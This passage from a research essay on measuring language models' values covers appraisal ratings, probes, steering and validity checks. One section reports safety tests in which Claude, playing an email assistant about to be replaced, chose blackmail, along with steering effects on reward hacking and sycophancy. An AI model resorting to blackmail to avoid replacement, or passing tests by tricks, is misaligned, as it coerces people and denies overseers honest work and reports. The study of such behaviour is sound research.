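If the ratings failed to reveal a value stated in the prompt, that would be strong evidence against the method, since they would be unlikely to reveal a subtler one. Success would be weaker evidence, because prompted values may be unusually easy to detect. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from a politeness task. A character has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker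 would say. The researchers used these choices to estimate the weights on being informative, being kind and seeming to be a certain kind of speaker. Prompting the model to be informative or kind moved the weights in the expected directions, but more sharply than the same goals do in people.

A value given to a model in a prompt may also work differently from one it acquired in training. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two share part of their internal mechanism, but that the part specific to prompted values makes a model follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. An appraisal test that detected prompted values might therefore be detecting how closely the model follows its prompt.

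Training the value into the model would be a stricter test. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to give particular weights to the attributes of various options, then estimated the weights from the models' choices by logistic regression. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so regression can recover known priorities even when the prompt doesn't state them.

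In that experiment, the researchers trained the model on choices between options and looked for the weights in the same kind of choice. An appraisal version would have to train the model on one kind of response and test it on another. Researchers could fine-tune a model on choices about parking, taxes and library books until it consistently put rules first, and then ask it to rate the nurse. If the effect of the rule on its ratings rose and the effect of helping stayed the same, the ratings would reveal a value that the researchers had trained into the model and that neither the prompt nor the story mentioned.

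## Appraisals and values in a model's internal activity

The experiments so far rely on a model's answers. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also examine the calculations behind those answers. In the nurse's case, they could look for internal activity that represents the broken rule, weaken that activity, and see whether the model becomes more lenient. This would be most useful for a model that had learned to give approved ratings, because its internal activity might not match those ratings.

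### Finding a concept and testing whether it matters

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every word or part of a word. To find out whether these numbers contain information about fairness, researchers can run the model on hundreds of stories that people have rated for fairness, then fit a formula that predicts the ratings from the activations. This formula is a probe. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *v*, then adds up the results and a constant *b*:

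predicted rating = *v*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and the probe had weights of 1 and 0.5 and a constant of 1. A story that produced activations of 2 and 1 would get a predicted rating of 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. The weights also define a direction in which the activations can be moved. Adding 0.4 times the weights to the activations changes them to 2.4 and 1.2, which raises the predicted rating to 4.0.

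A probe that works on new stories shows that the activations contain information about fairness, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model processes a story. They check whether the model's answer changes, because the probe's prediction will rise either way. They can also remove the part of the activations that lies along the direction, which should change the answer if it depended on that part.

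Pairs of answers can supply a direction without ratings. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. Subtracting the activations for the patient answer from those for the impatient one, over many such questions, gives a direction for short-sightedness.

The direction may still represent something other than what researchers intended. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical reports on their own states, checked for this by having another model judge pairs of steered answers. The judge picked the answer steered towards the intended concept 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the concept, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

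### Appraisals in a small model

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used these methods to look for appraisals in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They had ten open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, read the event descriptions that Troiano's team had collected and choose each writer's emotion from 13 options. The models were right about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers. The rest of the analysis covered only the events that each model had classified correctly, which numbered at least 2,700 per model.

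In all ten models, probes could identify the emotion from the middle layers about as well as from later ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy levelled off by layer 10. The researchers then copied activations from one event into the model's processing of another, for example from a guilty event into a joyful one. Copying from the middle layers often made the model name the first event's emotion. When the task was to name the first word of a text instead, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers do not have the same influence on every kind of answer.

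The researchers looked for appraisals only in Llama 3.2 1B. Probes for the writers' appraisal ratings also improved up to about layer 10 and then levelled off. Before steering with an appraisal's direction, the researchers subtracted whatever the other appraisals' directions could account for, because appraisals overlap. An unpleasant event, for instance, is often somebody else's fault. They then added or subtracted what was left at layer 9:

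| Change to the activations | Emotions the model named more often |
|---|---|
| More pleasantness | Joy and pride |
| Less pleasantness | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| More agency for other people | Anger |
| Less agency for other people | Guilt |
| More pleasantness and less agency for others | Pride, while joy disappeared |
| Less pleasantness and less agency for others | Guilt and fear, while anger disappeared |

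Appraisal theory predicts this pattern, since people tend to be proud of good things they did themselves and angry about bad things others did. Tak and colleagues chart how the share of each emotion changed but give no single figure for the size of the effect. The two disappearances suggest it could be large. Adding pleasantness sometimes made joy and pride less common when done in early layers, and had little effect in late ones.

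*CAREBench* found something similar using only the models' outputs. When the researchers swapped one person's explanation of an event for another's, most models changed both their appraisal ratings and their predictions of the emotion, especially if the two people had disagreed about goal congruence.

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals rather than the reverse. Joyful events are nearly always pleasant, so a probe for pleasantness could partly detect joy. The researchers removed each appraisal's overlap with other appraisals but not with emotions.

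The study reveals little about the model's values, because the probes learned to predict how the writers had appraised events in their own lives. Excluding events that a model labelled with a different emotion from the writer's was sensible for studying how models recognise emotions, but those events might have shown where the model's outlook differed from the writer's. The steering experiments also covered only pleasantness, other people's agency and predictability. Researchers could apply the same method to Troiano's ratings of norm compatibility.

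### Emotions in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises Sofroniew and colleagues' study of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded the activations typical of each emotion, and used them to define a direction for that emotion in the model's activation space.

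These directions respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. As researchers raised the dose to a life-threatening level, changing nothing else in the prompt, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. The "angry" direction became active when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, poorer users who spent heavily. During a long coding session, the "desperate" direction became active as Claude noted that it was using up its token budget.

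The response to the overdose resembles an appraisal, since it depends on how much harm the dose could do. But Claude could represent the situation as frightening without valuing the user's safety. It would need the same knowledge to write a convincing scene about an overdose.

Interpreting a direction also requires knowing whose emotion it represents. Anthropic reports that the directions mostly track whichever emotion is most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. When Claude tells a story, they follow the character and may return to Claude's own situation at the end. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) adds that Anthropic's study found separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker in a conversation. However, the present speaker's directions overlapped with those from the third-person stories, so the model seems to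 use much of the same machinery for its own side of a conversation as for fictional characters.

The character whose emotion a direction represents can change quickly within a conversation. In one safety test, Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The "desperate" direction first became active when Claude processed the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again when Claude, as Alex, reasoned about how little time was left and decided on blackmail. Averaging over the whole conversation would have mixed the executive's desperation with Alex's, and even Alex's belongs to a role Claude was playing.

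Steering the model along these directions changed its behavior. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of test runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Both directions had the same effects on reward hacking, in which a model passes a coding task's tests by a trick instead of solving the problem. According to Zare, steering also changed the rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

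Looking inside a model is useful mainly because it can reveal states that don't show in the model's words, as the reward hacking results illustrate. Weakening "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but sometimes with no sign of emotion in the text, so someone reading only the text could have missed the desperation. Because researchers induced the desperation themselves, these results don't show how often a model's words and internal activity diverge in normal use.

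Another experiment comes closer to measuring values. The researchers listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people of their savings, and had Claude choose between two at a time. Claude tended to prefer the activities that activated directions for pleasant emotions. Adding one of those directions to Claude's internal activity while it processed an option made it more likely to choose that option.

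This connects an internal reaction to the model's own choices, whereas Tak and colleagues connected appraisals to guesses about other people. But like a rating of goal congruence, a pleasant reaction doesn't show which value is at stake. Claude might react badly to the fraud because it harms old people, because it is illegal or because it involves lying. To separate these reasons, researchers would need activities that differ in only one respect, such as a legal way of misleading someone that does no harm.

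### Default values and prompted values

Han and colleagues looked for values directly. To compare the values a model expresses by default with those a prompt assigns, they ran 26,334 questions from real users through several open models, once with no instructions and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o mini labelled which answers expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. For each value, the researchers subtracted the average activations for answers that did not express it from the average for answers that did. This gave one direction for the default answers and another for the prompted ones.

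The researchers tested how much the overlap between the two directions mattered by steering with each one before and after subtracting what it shared with the other. The table shows the average rise in the steered value's score for Qwen2.5 7B, across ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Schwartz's questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
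| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the default direction lost 73% of its effect and the prompted direction lost 27%. In free-form answers, both lost about half. So the prompted direction's extra strength appears mostly when the model has to pick a point on a scale, as it would to give an appraisal rating.

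That extra strength may come from a general obedience that prompting a model with any value also produces. When the researchers subtracted the default direction from the prompted one for each value, the ten resulting directions were broadly similar (an average cosine similarity of 0.48, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Steering along their average made models follow even instructions they would normally refuse. Someone who wants to give a model a known value, such as conformity, could therefore add the default direction for that value instead of writing "you value conformity" in the prompt.

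The default mechanism also seems better suited to appraisals. An automated analysis suggested that units specific to the default expression of achievement respond to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks, even when the text doesn't name the value. Units specific to prompted security responded more to obvious words such as "warning" and "threat". A mechanism that relies on such words might not respond to a story like the nurse's.

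The part that the two mechanisms share looks most like a representation of values. When the researchers plotted it for all ten values, the points roughly matched Schwartz's circle. In *MACHIAVELLI*, a test of ethical conduct, steering with their direction for power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering with the one for benevolence reduced both.

Comparing directions with Schwartz's circle is a useful check, because a direction can steer a model well without representing the value. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 20 values and seven ways of finding directions. Four methods compare activations for answers that express a value with those for neutral answers. The other three adjust a direction until it makes the model choose the desired answers. The two groups steered about equally well towards the target value. But in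 Qwen3.5 9B, before it was fine-tuned into an assistant, the similarities between directions from the first group correlated with Schwartz's theory at 0.27 to 0.51, while the correlations for the second group were 0.03 to 0.12 and not significant.

The first group's directions also matched the theory more closely in how they affected other values, raising compatible ones and lowering opposing ones. A direction from the second group might make a model choose kind answers by some shortcut. Fine-tuning weakened the match with the theory for every method, and the best correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 in fine-tuned models, which are the kind people use.

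### Understanding a value or giving it weight

Finding a direction for benevolence doesn't show that a model is benevolent, because a model needs the concept to understand stories about kind people. It also needs the concept of power to understand stories about tyrants, so one would expect to find both directions in the same model, as Han and colleagues did. Their "default" directions show how a model expresses each value without being told to, but not which value it would prioritize.

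Zare considers a similar objection about emotions. Human writing already contains the relations between fear, anger and shame, so a model that learns to predict text could absorb them without having anything like emotions of its own. Steering can't refute this, because a concept that helps a model predict text will also affect the text it produces. Zare also applies standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for deciding whether a model represents a belief. One is that the representation affects the output, and steering provides good evidence of this for emotions. Another is that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, which nobody has yet established. For example, a direction for "unfair" found in stories about work should also identify unfairness in family quarrels.

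In the toy equation for the nurse's case, a probe for rule-breaking would most likely find *b*, the seriousness of the breach, rather than *w*<sub>rule</sub>, the weight the model gives it. A model needs to estimate *b* to understand the story, even if *w*<sub>rule</sub> is zero. A probe's high accuracy in detecting *b* is therefore no evidence that the model cares about rules.

Steering could still help estimate the weight. Suppose adding the rule-breaking direction raises a model's rating of how serious the breach was by 2 points and lowers its rating of how acceptable the nurse's conduct was by 1.5. Acceptability then falls by 0.75 for each point of seriousness. If steering the benefit to the patient raises acceptability by 0.5 for each point of benefit, the ratio of the two effects is 1.5. Like the ratios from the two-by-two experiment, this one would be most informative when compared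 with another model's. Researchers would have to check the method's assumption that the direction affects acceptability only through seriousness.

A further experiment could test whether an appraisal direction is related to a value direction. Researchers would use writers' ratings of how far events clashed with their own standards to find a direction for norm compatibility. They would use Han and colleagues' method to find a direction for conformity in the same layer of the same model. They could then measure how similar the two directions are and test whether each one affects the output that the other usually affects.

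*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the internal directions for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions, and also steered models with each. In a Gemma model, the two directions were very similar (cosine similarity 0.84), and each affected the other kind of sycophancy about as much as its own. In a Llama model, the similarity was −0.11, but steering revealed a link that measuring similarity alone would have missed. Steering with the direction for facts changed the rate of sycophancy about opinions by 19 percentage points, compared with 59 for the direction for opinions.

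In the nurse example, researchers would add the conformity direction to the model's internal activity while it rated the four versions of the two-by-two experiment. As with a prompt that assigns conformity, only the rule's effect should grow. They would then remove the direction and check whether the rule's effect shrank. Removal is the more important test, because adding a direction can give it an influence it doesn't normally have.

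If the effect did shrink, the model might have stopped caring about the rule or stopped noticing it. Other questions could help to separate these possibilities:

| Question after removing the direction | If it carried the model's understanding of rules | If it carried the weight the model gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Did the nurse break a rule? | More mistakes | No change |
| How would a strict manager rate her? | Less harshly than before | No change |
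| How acceptable was her conduct? | The rule matters less | The rule matters less |

Only the first two rows distinguish the explanations, so asking the model only for its own judgment would be inconclusive. The results might also be mixed, since a model may use some of the same activity to understand a rule and to apply it.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient model to start with, because Tak and colleagues have already located emotions in it and Han and colleagues have found its value directions. Researchers would still need to fit the appraisal probes.

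## Whether appraisals would agree with stated values, choices and actions

An appraisal experiment on the nurse's case might show that a model gives more weight to rules than people do. This finding would be of little use if it matched none of the model's stated values, choices or actions. Psychologists who develop a new questionnaire check that its scores correlate with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), correlate less with measures of different things (discriminant validity) and help predict later behavior (predictive validity). Nobody appears to have run these checks on a value score based on a language model's appraisals, but studies of other value measures suggest how the checks might turn out.

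### Correlations for and against the method

Suppose researchers used appraisals to score 44 models on how leniently each treats rule-breaking that helps someone. They could compare these scores with several others, using rough thresholds like these:

| Correlation of the appraisal score with | Encouraging | Discouraging |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model chooses to break a rule to help someone | 0.5 or more | Near 0 |
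| How often it breaks such rules while carrying out a task | 0.3 or more | Near 0 |
| Its score for an unrelated value, such as achievement | Clearly lower than the two above | As high as the two above |
| How positive its ratings are about everything | Near 0 | 0.5 or more |
| A personality score for agreeableness | Low | 0.5 or more |

When people answered Schwartz's two questionnaires, their scores for the same value correlated at 0.44 to 0.70, so a correlation of 0.5 between two measures of a model's values would be respectable. A lower correlation between measured values and behavior would still be useful, because behavior depends on much besides values.

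The last two rows matter because chatbots tend to be pleasant. A model that describes everyone kindly would go easy on the nurse whatever weight it gave to rules, and it might go easy on rule-breakers in other tests too. Partial correlation shows how much agreement remains after researchers account for such a trait. If *x* is the appraisal score, *y* the score from choices and *z* agreeableness,

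*r*<sub>*xy*·*z*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*xy*</sub> − *r*<sub>*xz*</sub>*r*<sub>*yz*</sub>) ÷ √((1 − *r*<sub>*xz*</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>*yz*</sub>²)).

If *x* and *y* correlate at 0.5 but each correlates at 0.7 with agreeableness, the partial correlation is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or 0.02, so the appraisals add almost no information beyond agreeableness. If each correlates with agreeableness at only 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.48.

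Noise can make a good measure look bad. If two measures of the same thing have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their correlation will typically be no higher than 0.63, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. The estimated correlation will also be imprecise if there are few models. With 44 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.24 to 0.69, and the true uncertainty is greater because many models belong to the same few families.

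### Two ways of scoring Schwartz's values

One possible benchmark for comparison already resembles appraisal. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write five answers to each of 104 questions from chatbot conversations, an advice column and a Reddit forum. They had 681 people complete a short version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and rate how similar answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each answer. An answer counts as a measure of security, for example, only if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters valued security.

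This procedure doesn't rely on anyone's impression of which value a text expresses, and such impressions are unreliable. Only 11% of the answers GPT-4o first wrote to express particular values had the intended link with people's values. In samples from two earlier datasets, the existing labels were confirmed for 5% and 10% of the texts. Picking events for an appraisal test by intuition could be just as unreliable.

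Some of the correlations between answers and values in *Value Portrait* may be due to chance, though. With 5,200 pairs of an answer and a value, and 46 raters for each, chance alone would produce over 200 correlations stronger than 0.3, positive or negative. *Value Portrait* found 549. Repeating the ratings with new people would show which ones to keep.

Forty-four models then rated the same answers. Most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. Ratings were also consistent across answers linked to the same value, with scores for internal consistency ranging from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, where 1 is the maximum.

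But the evidence that these answers measure values comes from studies of people. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. The answers used to measure benevolence in people may instead reflect something else in a model.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 106 models on the same ten values, but used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, politics and work. Each question appeared with 625 descriptions of circumstances, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers combined the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer, using a key that lists the values each question counts for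 or against.

The results look quite different from those in *Value Portrait*. Stimulation came first for nine of the 12 commercial models whose rankings the researchers list. GPT-4o's top three were stimulation, universalism and achievement, whereas most models in *Value Portrait* scored low on achievement and near the middle on stimulation and universalism.

There are two reasons to be more suspicious of the survey scores. In tests on two small models, the published changes in stimulation are all multiples of an eighth, which suggests that very few questions measure it. Under the same scoring key, power is also the second-highest value of the average person worldwide. That is odd, because *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that models score low on power in Schwartz's questionnaire, and that people's average profile there correlates with the models' at 0.91.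 Whichever set of scores is better, an appraisal measure that agreed with one would probably disagree with the other.

### Choices in dilemmas and in conversation

Choices may be a better measure of values than ratings. Huang and colleagues collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions for each request, based on each of Schwartz's ten values. They turned these into 15,000 questions with four options. Ten models answered them, and 47 people answered about 110 each. Each participant's score for a value, whether model or person, was how often they picked the actions based on it.

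The ten models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair. Correlations between individual people's profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Yet the people's average profile correlated with the models' average at 0.99.

One possible reason is that some options are better advice. An action based on power may be a poor suggestion for a worried parent, whoever is choosing. If so, the profiles partly describe the options. They also make agreement with these choices a weak test of a new measure, because a method that assigned every model the average human profile would agree almost perfectly. It would be fairer to test whether appraisals predict how models *differ*, but these models hardly differ.

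Models differ more when the dilemmas are harder. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives models 3,000 dilemmas in which they take the role of an AI system. In one, a monitoring system finds that another AI is exaggerating how well an experimental medicine works, but reporting this would deprive dying children of it. Telling the truth counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The paper uses these wins to rank 16 values with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Care ranked among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That difference is large enough to test whether an appraisal measure can predict it.

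A choice can also depend on whether the question names the values at stake. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) studied this with DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday problems. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it is supported by values such as honesty and courage, and keeping quiet by values such as privacy and independence. The models chose once without seeing these values and once with a list of them.

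Fine-tuned models, except Llama 3 8B, generally made the same choice with and without the list more often than their untuned versions did. Larger models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families were usually more consistent too. Appraisals should predict the choices made without the list, because those depend only on the situation. If they predicted only the choices made with the list, they would probably be measuring how a model responds to words such as "honesty".

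A model's priorities can also differ between short and long answers. Nair and Wang asked the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values they ranked highest. The priorities in these lists correlated only weakly with those in the models' choices. All the models were small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so newer ones may be more consistent.

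The politeness task from Murthy and colleagues, in which a model chooses what to say about someone's cake, offers a narrower but more precise yardstick. There are eight possible replies, such as "amazing" and "not terrible", and the researchers assume that a speaker tends to choose replies *u* with a high total value,

*U*(*u*) = *ω*<sub>inf</sub>*U*<sub>inf</sub>(*u*) + *ω*<sub>soc</sub>*U*<sub>soc</sub>(*u*) + *ω*<sub>pre</sub>*U*<sub>pre</sub>(*u*).

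The three parts stand for informing the baker, being kind, and presenting oneself as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The researchers also ask each model separately whether a phrase is literally true of a cake with a given number of stars. Otherwise, a model that interprets "not terrible" unusually could get the wrong weights *ω*. Asking the nurse's colleagues what they expect to happen before comparing their values addresses the same problem.

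Appraisals would be easy to add to this task. A model could rate how wrong it is to praise a one-star cake and how hurtful it is to criticize one. Models with a high weight on conveying the truth should judge the false praise more harshly, but that weight should not affect how they rate unrelated events, such as a form submitted late.

Measuring self-presentation separately could help with discriminant validity, by showing whether appraisals reflect benevolence or only the wish to seem kind. When Murthy and colleagues told models to make a baker feel good, the models put a lot of weight on self-presentation but little on the baker's feelings or the truth, a pattern the researchers associate with sycophancy. They also found that models that reasoned before replying presented themselves as more informative than those that replied at once, so any comparison with appraisals should use the same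 reasoning setting for both tasks.

### When models' statements and actions disagree

Models' choices in tests often conflict with their stated values. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the ten questionnaire scores correlated with the ten choice scores at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which value mattered more in every pair of the study's 16 values. The resulting rankings correlated negatively with the rankings from choices, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices.

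Researchers call such mismatches a value-action gap, but they don't necessarily mean that a model misreports its values. Privacy may seem less important than truthfulness when the two are compared in the abstract, yet still deserve priority when a system is about to leak somebody's medical records. Picking an option in a dilemma is also only a statement about what to do, rather than an action.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the advice models write with the values they say it should express. For each of 4,941 requests for guidance, a model first said whether advice to this person should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning, and another model judged which values the advice expressed. The table shows how well the advice matched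 the earlier statements on 500 of the requests, as an F1 score where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All the models did better than chance, but reasoning made the match worse for three of the four. Stimulation, power or achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, because the reasoning looks principled but doesn't determine what the model then writes. Correcting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

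Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Advice that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral towards it, so a model inclined to encourage both security and benevolence that wrote only about security would be marked wrong on benevolence. The judge also made mistakes, and its agreement with human annotators was substantial but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.62).

How well a model's stated values match its choice of actions can depend on an unrelated event earlier in the prompt. For the bachelor's thesis *Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions*, Onen (2026) asked three models whether they endorsed a value and which of six actions best fitted it. The match was low (F1 between 0.22 and 0.27). Imagining a disgusting event beforehand raised the score by 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B, while imagining a joyful one lowered it by 0.19 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Answering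 appraisal questions also involves dwelling on events, so researchers should put the appraisals and the comparison task in separate conversations.

An appraisal ranking of Claude's values can't agree closely with both its stated ranking and its chosen ranking, because those two correlate at −0.318 across the same 16 values. An appraisal ranking that correlated with the choices at 0.9 could correlate with the statements at no more than 0.13, and one that correlated equally with both could do so at no more than 0.58. A researcher who tried several benchmarks and reported only the best result could therefore make almost any measure look valid.

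A study can avoid this problem by stating in advance which measure the appraisals should match, and why. For implicit values, the natural choice is a set of decisions that don't name the values, as in the first version of DailyDilemmas. Low agreement with a questionnaire would then count against the method much less than low agreement with those decisions.

Researchers can also check whether the scores fit together as Schwartz's theory predicts, without comparing them to an outside measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models' answers to value questionnaires tend to violate the theory's circular pattern, but that a method for scoring values in free-form text largely reproduced it. Appraisal scores should follow the same pattern, so models that are strict about rules should also tend to score high on tradition and low on self-direction.

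### Agreement between similar tasks

Two measures can also agree because they test nearly the same thing. One example is *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026), which examines how strongly people and models associate Straattaal with having a migration background. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages.

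People sorted words and names as fast as they could, in a test where quick responses suggest an automatic association. They then used sliders to rate how strongly they associated Straattaal and standard Dutch with a migration background. The two measures correlated at only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Models can't take a reaction-time test in the same sense, so they assigned each word to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas, and then did the rating task. Their "implicit" and explicit measures correlated at 0.58.

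The correlation rose to 0.67 (the paper also gives this figure as 0.73) when the word task named the language varieties and social groups. The rating task always names them, so this change made the two tasks more alike, which Oldenhof and colleagues suggest may partly explain the increase. The correlation also covers prompts that told a model to answer as someone who does or doesn't speak Straattaal. Such an instruction can shift both measures together, even if the models themselves have no lasting differences in attitude.

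The researchers then gave the models' word task to 40 people. In 100 of 160 attempts, people assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with migration and every standard word to the other name. They had probably noticed what the task was about and answered accordingly, so an indirect question can still produce a deliberate answer. Oldenhof and colleagues doubt that the human distinction between automatic and deliberate attitudes applies to language models at all.

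Appraisals have the same weakness. A model rates both "The act was wrong by my own standards" and "It is important to me to follow rules" on a numeric scale, and a story about a nurse breaking a rule is fairly obviously about rule-following. A correlation of 0.6 between the two ratings might show little more than that a model answers similar questions similarly. It would be more convincing if a model's rating of the nurse predicted how strictly it advised someone, in its own words, about an unpaid parking fine. Measurements of the same value in two formats should also correlate more strongly than measurements of two different values in one format.

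### Would appraisals predict actions better than questionnaires do?

The main argument for appraisals is that they concern particular events. A questionnaire item about following rules doesn't mention what might be lost by following them, whereas the nurse's case includes a patient who would go without medicine. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also identifies as a weakness that it is easy to tell which value a questionnaire item measures. An appraisal question at least doesn't name the value.

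Answers about concrete situations seem to be more stable too. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% on average and scores from choices by 2.5%. Chiu and colleagues report that the value rankings from their dilemmas help predict harmful behavior in HarmBench, a separate safety test. This is stronger evidence than the similar result within their own dilemmas. There, one model labelled both the values behind an action and the risks it posed, which could be the only reason the labels were related.

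However, those successes involved choices, whereas an appraisal is still a rating in words. A model has nothing to lose by condemning the nurse, but when it manages a hospital's medicine records, it has instructions to follow and a task to finish, and it may break a rule that it would defend when judging someone else. Fine-tuning could also have taught the model approved judgments about rule-breaking, as it did approved answers about values. Asking for careful ratings might even make matters worse, because reasoning reduced the match between stated values and advice in most of the models that Rakshit and colleagues tested.

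Appraisals would probably predict choices about similar events better than questionnaires would, if only because the tasks are similar. It is much less certain that they would predict actions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues for checking test scores against real tasks instead of artificial scenarios, and researchers could do something close to this with the nurse's case.

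Researchers could give each model control of a simulated pharmacy system and ask it to get a patient's tablets ready before he leaves. The approved procedure would take too long, and the faster one would require recording returned tablets as new stock, which the rules forbid. After running many variations of this task, they would try to predict how often each model broke the rule, first from its questionnaire score alone and then with its appraisal score added. The appraisals should concern other subjects, such as taxes and library books, so that any improvement couldn't be explained by their similarity to the pharmacy task. If the appraisal score didn't improve predictions for models left out of the original analysis, the questionnaire would be the better choice because it costs less. The test would also require the models to treat the pharmacy as real, which recent models often don't.

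## What else could produce a model's ratings

Suppose a model condemns the nurse but breaks a similar rule when it runs the simulated pharmacy. It may weigh rules differently when it has a task to finish. Or its ratings may never have reflected its own priorities. It may have reported what most people think, answered as a character, reacted to the form of the question or tried to look good in a test. The questions may mean something different for a model than for a person, and some patterns in the answers may follow from the meanings of words. Researchers can test most of these explanations separately, because each predicts that the ratings will change under different conditions.

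### Knowing what most people think

Models are very good at estimating what people consider appropriate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 how Americans would rate 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as crying on a bus, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They also had 555 people rate some of the combinations. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of the participants. The comparison favours the models, since only they were estimating the average, but they can clearly predict these norms well.

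A model that knows how people tend to judge such acts could answer "How wrong was the nurse's act?" by estimating what most people would say. To check, researchers can ask "How do you judge this?" and "How would most people judge this?" in separate conversations. If the model answers 3 out of 7 both times, it may have reported the majority's view twice, it may share that view, or it may assume that other people see things as it does. If it answers 3 for itself and 5 for most people, it isn't just repeating its estimate of public opinion.

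A model's own opinion often matches its prediction of what most people think. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. A model's two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on sayings. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Many of the models are old, and statements such as "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic" have little to do with values.

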